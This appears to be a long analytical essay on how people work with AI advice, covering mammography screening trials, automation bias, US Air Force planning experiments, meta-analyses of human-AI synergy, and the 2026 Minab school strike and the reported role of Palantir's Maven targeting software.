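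In Lång's interim results, the program put 490 of the 39,996 women in the AI group in its highest-risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 recalls to the group's total of 861. The radiologists probably spared most of those 301 women an unnecessary recall, although the interim analysis came too early to show whether any of them later developed cancer.

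At the other end of the scale, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one per 5,000 examinations. Some women with scores below 10 were recalled because they had reported symptoms such as a lump, which software that analyzes only images cannot take into account. Radiologists therefore seem to have added most by rejecting false alarms, and much less by finding cancers that the software had rated unlikely.

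The AI group's advantage in detection rose from 20% in the interim results to 29% in the full trial. Lundagård's *New study* attributes the rise to radiologists learning to work with the software, which had not changed. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other, and with numbers that small the rise could easily be due to chance.

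### When wrong advice misleads radiologists

Experiments with deliberately chosen errors show more clearly how bad advice can affect radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the results by radiologists' level of experience.

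| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after bad advice.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of how readers perform when AI misses a cancer, published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial program's marks. For the 14 cancers that the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intensively. Because the readers now missed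 more of the same cancers as the program, they were less useful as a second check.

When the program had marked healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. This makes the fall in sensitivity harder to interpret, because readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round would show both changes. The cases were also very different from those in ordinary screening, since 40 of the 60 involved cancer.

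Lång's team expected the scores to bias radiologists and tried to use that bias, reasoning that a low score would discourage needless recalls and a high score would make radiologists look harder. They took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the bias had done no harm, but that rate measures only needless recalls. If a low score leads a radiologist to dismiss a visible cancer, the mistake is more likely to show up later as an interval cancer. The 2026 results are therefore a better test of harm, and they suggest that the workflow's benefits at least offset any such mistakes. Lång's team also warned that radiologists might rely on AI more heavily once trials had shown it to be safe.

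### When radiologists underuse good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite problem. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but the predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists.

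The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, moving their estimates about 18% closer to them. This helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of the rule for odds that Edwards had given to a computer:

log(odds after advice) = d × log(odds before advice) + b × log(L)

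Here L is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, given what the radiologist has already seen. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists gave about the right weight to their own opinion but too little to the AI's (*b* below 1), which the paper calls *automation neglect*. They also worked out L as if they and the AI had looked at different evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray.

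The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, does more damage because it can move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. If their only mistake is to give the AI too little weight, their estimate still moves in the right direction, so the advice can't make their decisions worse on average. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that prediction multiplies the odds by about 3.9. A radiologist who has seen a shadow and thinks the chance is 50% would raise it to 79% by applying that multiplier. But the AI analysed the same shadow and gave only 30%, which may be a reason to go below 50%.

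A radiologist can show both automation neglect and automation bias, giving the AI less weight than its accuracy warrants across many cases but still following it on cases where it is wrong. Telling radiologists to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring suggested instead training the software to concentrate on what radiologists tend not to notice, so that its advice adds new information.

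Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. This does not contradict MASAI, because their evidence comes from chest X-rays and the comparison depends partly on how well people use probabilities. Part of MASAI's benefit may have come from directing the second radiologist to the riskiest 7% of examinations, which requires no skill at combining probabilities.

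### Other places for the radiologist

A programme can keep the two opinions separate by making AI the second reader. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD did this without showing radiologists the AI's results. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. In this arrangement, automation bias can't affect the radiologist's first opinion, but it may still affect the people who settle disagreements.

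*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated the same replacement on 115,973 past British mammograms, using Google's software. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for recall because the images differed from the earlier ones. A hospital that skipped this step could get many more false alarms or misses than the simulation predicted.

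Other programmes keep both radiologists. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists could choose whether to use AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at similar recall rates. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's because the women were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

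In the British GEMINI study, AI monitored a human team. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled disagreements. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. This arrangement keeps the first readers independent and can catch cancers they miss, but it adds work, whereas MASAI reduced it.

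Radiologists' workload falls most when software clears low-risk examinations without them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography* (2026) tested this on 31,301 women in Spain, with two radiologists using AI support to read the remaining examinations. Workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to count as non-inferior. Every woman also had ordinary double reading, so nobody depended on the software alone.

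Norwegian data give an estimate of how many cancers such a policy would miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the 70% of examinations the software rated least risky contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had detected, or 1.8%. In 12 of those 107, both radiologists had given the image more than a low suspicion rating. The low-risk group also contained 625 interval cancers, but pairs of radiologists had already failed to find those. Removing people would therefore add few missed cancers, and radiologists might find more than that number if they spent the time saved on harder cases. The policy would still be hard to explain to a woman whose cancer was visible on an image that no person had looked at.

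It is also unclear who would be responsible for that mistake. Lång's team noted that leaving the recall decision to radiologists fits established legal requirements, while using AI as the only reader remains legally uncertain. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Spanish researchers called for more study of the same problem.

Britain has chosen to have at least one radiologist read every mammogram in EDITH, a trial that opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that the trial will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether some mammograms need only one radiologist. A trial this large could measure differences in interval cancers more precisely than MASAI did, if its researchers follow the women for long enough. It cannot show what would happen if no radiologist read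 a mammogram, because at least one reads each of them.

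## Experiments that compare human teams with human-machine teams

Researchers could test MASAI's workflow on real cancers, but a military staff seldom learns whether a plan it rejected would have worked. The US Air Force has therefore used simulated battles to test planning software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

### The Air Force's planning sprints

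In each round, programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building prototype software. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, then worked on simulated problems with and without the software. The Air Force published its results in three articles from a public affairs office: *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Some figures for the second round come from Major General Robert Claude's remarks to reporters at a conference, which Breaking Defense covered in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

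| | Round 1, April 2025 | Round 2, summer 2025 | Round 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions towards an object, from attack to rescue, are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best available weapon for each target | Draw up whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and risk |
| People | US and Canadian battle managers | Battle management crews | US, Canadian and British operators |
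| Software builders | 5 teams | 7 teams | 7 teams |
| Time | Seven times shorter with software | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Under 1 minute for software, about 19 minutes for people |
| Options | Three times as many valid ones from software | 10 from software, 3 from people | No count published |
| Share valid | Software erred about as often as people | Software about as accurate as people; one tool 70% | Best tool 97%, people 48% |

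The Air Force designed the scenarios, judged the plans and announced the results. Its articles don't state how many crews took part or how much their results varied, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference could be due to chance. In the first round, crews used the software after working through a similar scenario without it. Practice may account for some of the gain, though it is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster.

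The second round showed how speed can make checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of a tool's 6,000 solutions were valid, the other 1,800 would be invalid, and a person who spent a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check them all. The errors were also subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude described a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, which would look sensible to anyone who hadn't checked the forecast. Claude concluded that a person would have to stay in the loop to make sure plans were viable, but at that rate a person could check only a small fraction of them.

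Several things favoured the software in the third round, so the figures of 97% and 48% are not decisive. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, on these advantages. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and people forgot parts of them. The company behind the best tool had tidied the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The 97% is also the best tool's result, while the 48% appears to cover people's plans in general.

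The 97% is for plans that the software made by itself, not plans that people had corrected or chosen with its help. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so people evidently expected to change it. The published figures for this round don't show whether their changes made the plans better or worse.

Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a crew arrives at a plan it can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would save about 8% of the total time. The Air Force hopes to build software for the other steps, but Ohlund said none of the tools in the third round was ready for operational use.

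Two more rounds in 2026 included Space Force personnel. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends from the May round resembled the earlier successes. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes the July round but does not compare speed or accuracy.

### When people think a teammate is a machine

In DASH, crews could consult the software as a tool. An AI that serves as a crew member may affect its human teammates even if it does its own job well. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, tested this with three-member crews who steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the surroundings.

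Ten crews consisted of three people. In the other twelve, two people flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. An expert member of the research team actually operated Alice's controls and spoke for her. The all-human crews still got through more rings, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The difference was clear at the intermediate and hard levels but not at the easy one.

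Alice's teammates made more control movements, talked less and had wider pupils (a sign of arousal) than people in the all-human crews. Over three sessions they came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy, but their crews did not catch up with the all-human crews.

Because a person played Alice, the weaknesses of real AI cannot explain the result. This suggests that her teammates' beliefs about her affected it, but the two kinds of crew also differed in other ways. The third member of an all-human crew was a beginner who learned the task alongside the others, while Alice's operator already knew it and had trained to behave the same way every time. The all-human crews also flew in an earlier phase of the experiment, so the researchers did not assign people to the two kinds of crew at random. A cleaner test would put the same expert in every crew and tell only half the crews that the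 expert was an AI.

Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication contributed to the poor results, but it can't be the main cause, because the gap was about as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to speak. The extra control movements are more likely to be the main cause, since three people who each overcorrect will keep disrupting one another's corrections.

The label may matter less when the machine only gives advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which people changed their minds by similar amounts whether the advice was labelled as coming from a person or from an AI. People can easily ignore who gave the advice if it is good, but a crew member has to predict what a teammate will do in the next second, and people may find that harder when they think the teammate is a machine.

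### One person with an AI, or two people

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) ran a much larger experiment with a real AI. In October 2024 they randomly paired each of 2,234 people with either another person or GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The AI could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an advertisement. The researchers did not tell people what kind of partner they had, though nearly everyone with an AI guessed correctly.

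People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They gave instructions and let the AI do more of the writing. They also produced 50% more advertisements per worker.

These figures are per worker, and a pair of people contains two workers. The published totals imply that a person with an AI made about 5.8 advertisements and a pair of people about 7.6, so the AI did some of a second person's work but not all of it. An employer who pays by the hour would prefer the AI, but one who needs the most advertisements from each pair would prefer two people.

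Independent raters scored the AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The AI pairs' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, and people saw them nearly five million times. The two groups' advertisements got similar click rates at a similar cost. A manager who looked only at the number of advertisements or the ratings of the text would have expected a clearer advantage for the AI pairs.

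No one in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the AI added to what one person would have done, or whether a human partner was a help or a distraction.

### Beating the person and beating both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that measured all three possibilities: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results. To combine scores as different as diagnostic accuracy and writing quality, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

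g = J × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ s

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, pooled across the two groups, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. With 60 participants, *J* is about 0.99. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the combination scored about 5 points higher than the baseline.

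The answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the person alone, a positive *g* means that the AI helped the person, which Vaccaro and colleagues call *augmentation*. If the baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, a positive *g* means that the combination beat both, which they call *synergy*. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. The table includes those results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

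| Combination compared with | Experiments to June 2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A company's claim that its product makes doctors more accurate may therefore be true even when the product is more accurate without the doctors.

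The baseline for synergy is strict because the researchers identify the better performer from the results, and luck sometimes inflates that performer's score. An organisation choosing in advance may not know which will do better. Results also vary greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

Who was stronger alone made a great difference in the earlier set. When the person was stronger, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study:

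| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right. The possible gains were considerable in both tasks. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time on hotel reviews and 95% on birds. People came close to that limit on birds but reached only 69% on reviews.

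This is a problem for human oversight as AI improves, because the AI will outperform people more often. For DASH, the earlier experiments suggest that if a tool's plans are 97% valid and people's own are 48% valid, people who revise the tool's plans may well make some of them worse. There can still be legal or moral reasons to have a person decide, but the Air Force would need to measure how the person's changes affect the plans.

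Performance also depended on the type of work. The human-machine combination did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that required choosing between set options (*g* = −0.27), and slightly better on tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = +0.19), though a gain that small could be due to chance.

In more than 95% of the earlier systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion. The newer experiments offer more support for dividing the work, since combinations that did so came closer to synergy. MASAI's workflow divides the work in this way, because software determines where a second radiologist should look.

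The 2026 estimate for synergy rests on the 171 of 1,955 results that included a test of the AI alone, a small and perhaps unusual subset. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which would catch frequent mistakes but could miss rarer ones. Still, the new set hardly overlaps with the old one, and its results point in the same direction.

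### Learning from results

One explanation for these losses is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the earlier figures. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies gave *outcome feedback*, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case.

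Results tended to be better with feedback (*g* = +0.12) than without it (−0.17), but the evidence was weak. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.4 for a difference, which works like the likelihood ratios in Edwards's system. Someone who thought the odds were even beforehand should now be about 70% sure that feedback matters.

The evidence is stronger for experiments in which the AI explained its answers. When people also received feedback, the combinations tended to outperform both the human and the AI working alone (+0.30), but without feedback they did clearly worse than the better of the two (−0.31). The Bayes factor was 21, which would raise a 50% probability to about 95%. This makes sense because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not it is right, and people need to see outcomes before they can tell the difference.

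None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so some other difference between the studies may explain the better results with feedback. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback is also hard to get for many decisions where mistakes can kill. A radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed cancer. A commander learns the outcome of a whole operation, which depends on many choices. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines this problem using a naval game. Each of 26 players had five aircraft to divide between attack and defence over seven one-minute turns. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on attack, and another recommended how many to keep for defence.

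Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample is small, and no group received immediate feedback for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the confusion came from the delay. It does show that people may learn the wrong lesson when they are told the final score. A useful debriefing would trace which recommendation led to which loss, as investigators could do for the crew of the Vincennes using the ship's recordings.

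### Talking to the machine

Most of the advice in the earlier experiments went one way, but a person using a chatbot can ask why, point out a mistake or try a different approach. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models.

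People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and GPT-4o alone answered 71%. Conversation with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to a higher level than either achieved alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, answered only 39% correctly alone but still raised people's accuracy by about 16 points. People improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers.

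Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with explanations. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast suggests that conversation helps people catch a machine's errors. But the two datasets involved different tasks and AI systems, and nobody randomly assigned people to conversation or one-way advice.

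The people who gained more from conversation with the AI were not always those who did best alone. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what information the AI had tended to collaborate better, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves. If this holds in other settings, an organisation's most accurate analyst may not be the best person to supervise an AI.

Both models date from 2024. Today's best models would get many more of these questions right, which leaves less for a person to add. A conversation also takes time, which a radiologist may have but a Patriot crew does not.

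### Who should judge first

When people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, their errors are more independent of its errors. Edwards hid the computer's running total from his judges, hoping for a similar effect.

Having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation also leaves a record of what the recommendation changed. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption (2025)*, online workers saw an AI recommendation only after making an initial choice. If people see the recommendation first and then agree with it, neither researchers nor anyone investigating a bad decision can tell whether they would have reached the same answer without it.

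It is less clear from the evidence that people give more accurate final answers when they judge first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised chatbot that gave either the first opinion or the second. They scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians using conventional resources when the chatbot went first, and 6.8 points higher when the clinician went first. The difference of about 3 points between the two orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). This result implies a plausible range from about 2 points in favour of the clinician going first to about 8 points in favour of the chatbot going first.

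Seeing the AI's opinion first may help clinicians when it is right and harm their decisions when it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, the average score will look good and can hide that harm. A hospital that wants clinicians to catch the AI's rare mistakes should compare the two orders, AI first and clinician first, on those mistakes.

Some systems leave people no time to form their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had an AI assistant during the consultation. Their top three diagnoses included a correct one in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for doctors without the assistant. This is good evidence of augmentation, but the study did not test whether doctors would catch the assistant's errors.

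Judging first would also use up most of the time that DASH's software saved, since crews took 16 to 19 minutes to make their own plans. Before looking at the software's options, a crew could instead write down the conditions that any plan must meet, such as suiting the cloud cover over the target. This would take much less time than making a full plan, and it might catch the problem with the infrared-guided weapon that Claude described.

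## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

Bad plans in the DASH rounds harmed nobody, but five months after the third round, American staffs were using planning software in a real war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The bombing had begun about an hour earlier, and parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home.

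The United States has not published its findings, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk in a video of a strike beside the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. In *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, an Associated Press story published by the Daily Herald, a US official and a second person briefed on a preliminary military investigation both blamed outdated intelligence.

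Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, the same media had reported at least 175 deaths, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter.

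### From the database to the launch

Nearly everything known about the decisions inside the military comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The Washington Post talked to more than a dozen, CNN relied on three for its main claims, and Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, some of whom described normal practice rather than this strike.

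| Stage | What is supposed to happen | What reportedly happened at Minab | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | The agency responsible for a site keeps its entry current | The school building was still on the target list | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Satellite imagery | Analysts notice changes and correct the entry | An analyst noticed in 2019, but logged it in a system with no link to the main database | Erfan |
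| Choice of targets | Staff re-verify old information before using it | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the information was out of date | Cohen |
| Planning | Software supplies coordinates and priorities | Some staff expected the software to flag stale information, and it did not | Erfan |
| Final review | People look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images | Albergotti |
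| Approval | Lawyers advise, and usually a three-star commander approves | It is unclear who approved | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Launch | The Navy fires at the approved coordinates | Two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds | Erfan |

The entry had once been correct, or nearly correct. In 2013 the school and a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy shared one compound. By early 2016 a wall separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from 2017 and 2018 show a play area, a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting, describes an image from December 2025 that shows people apparently playing in the yard. The entry had therefore been wrong for about ten years, and anyone who compared old and new images had a good chance of noticing. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

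It is less certain what the entry called the building. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not tell whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for the depot.

Several people should have checked this target, but three reviewers are hardly better than one if they all work from the same entry. An error in that entry would then reach the analyst, the lawyer and the commander, just as the test data reached all four command posts in 1979.

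### What Maven does

The planning software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes this as the first such public statement about individual American strikes.

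People often call all of Maven "AI", but it combines functions that can fail in different ways:

| Function | What it does | How it could contribute to a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|
| Data display | Combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data on one screen | Old data looks as current as new data |
| Planning workflow | Suggests and ranks targets, gives coordinates, and helps match weapons to them | A wrong entry moves towards a strike in minutes instead of hours |
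| Language model | Scans and summarises documents; in February 2026 this was Anthropic's Claude | A summary leaves out a warning, or repeats an error from the document |

The databases that hold the target entries are older and separate. Xinhua names the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and its intended successor, MARS. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies."

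Reports differ on how large a part the software played in choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources described a smaller role for Claude, summarising documents, and said that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, a base in Minab would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades. A former senior defence official similarly told the Post that they would have been surprised if the site was not already on a list.

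According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Maven could have done so by ranking an entry that a person had written in the older list years before. The mistake can be explained without a language model, and none of these accounts contains evidence that Claude processed anything about the school.

### Old data, bypassed warnings and missing staff

In March the usual explanation was human error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because software can compare thousands of images and search the internet for schools. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compared Minab to a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike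 there that killed 10 civilians. Maven can't be a necessary part of the explanation if the military made such mistakes before it had the system.

CNN's July report placed the blame higher in the chain of command. Its three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets as the war approached. Analysts had time to update only the most urgent targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, so many others went forward on old information. On this account, someone had noticed the general problem of outdated intelligence, though not at Minab specifically, and senior commanders decided to go ahead.

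Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the inquiry cited two further causes, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated images. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, a figure that Michigan Public had also reported in March. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI goes well beyond this, because the Pentagon has published no conclusion and Bloomberg reported AI as one of several causes.

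These explanations are mostly compatible. The mistake required an outdated entry, and commanders and reviewers had chances to catch it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can matter even if it didn't create the bad intelligence, because it can amplify existing failures. That seems the best way to reconcile Crootof's point with Bloomberg's. Without Maven, the staff probably could not have prepared so many targets for the first day, and a strike on a low-priority building might have been delayed until someone looked at it again.

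It is unclear why some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to supply warnings about old information if the databases already carried them. Perhaps the warnings stayed in the databases and the people planning strikes in Maven never saw them. Each group could then have assumed that the other had checked. This is a guess that the inquiry's interviews could confirm or rule out.

An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted the inquiry's findings to the command in April 2026. Lawmakers demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible but doubted there could be "a conclusive report". The findings were still secret on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. By comparison, the Pentagon published its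 inquiry into the Vincennes within two months.

CENTCOM had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviews all relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They linked it to the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced the assessment and took a long time because the failures went back years. Crews kept striking Iran while CENTCOM, according to one of the sources, had "locked down" what it learned from the interviews.

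### A warning that commanders could override

If a program generated the warnings, the officers choosing targets were a machine-monitored human team. The evidence that a program generated them is fairly good but second-hand. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts embedded in the Pentagon's target-development platform, and Xinhua says both databases marked the Iranian entries for updating before use. But Common Dreams describes messages that officials received, and Anadolu's *CNN* (2026) describes messages between intelligence and military officials, so people may have sent some of the warnings.

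Unlike the nuisance alerts at Reagan airport, these warnings warranted action because the information really was old. Checking it would have taken hours the staff did not have. Overriding a warning had no consequences for an officer that day, but obeying it made the officer late with the list superiors were demanding.

A warning about age also doesn't show which targets have changed. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 targets carry one, and that seven of the 700 have since become civilian sites. A commander who overrides all the warnings will be right about 99% of those 700 targets but will still approve attacks on seven civilian sites. The 2019 analyst's note would have been far more useful because it concerned the Minab site specifically, but it was in the wrong system.

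The Pentagon could make such a warning impossible to override, as it did with the coded lock on a Minuteman missile. The software would keep a target off the list until an analyst had entered a recent image. This brings back the "always/never" dilemma, because a lock that stops an attack on a school will also delay one on a missile launcher that is about to fire. Staff in a hurry may also get past the lock without doing the check, much as surgical staff in Copenhagen ticked off checklist items that nobody had said aloud.

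A rule limited to fixed sites would have fewer drawbacks. The analysts were sensible to update mobile threats first, since these were the most dangerous and the most likely to move. By the same reasoning, the unverified buildings could wait, because a building will still be there next week. Commanders could object that sailors and equipment leave a naval base once the bombing starts, so a delay would let some of them escape. But they would have to make that argument for a particular base, under their own names, and could no longer dismiss hundreds of warnings to meet a deadline.

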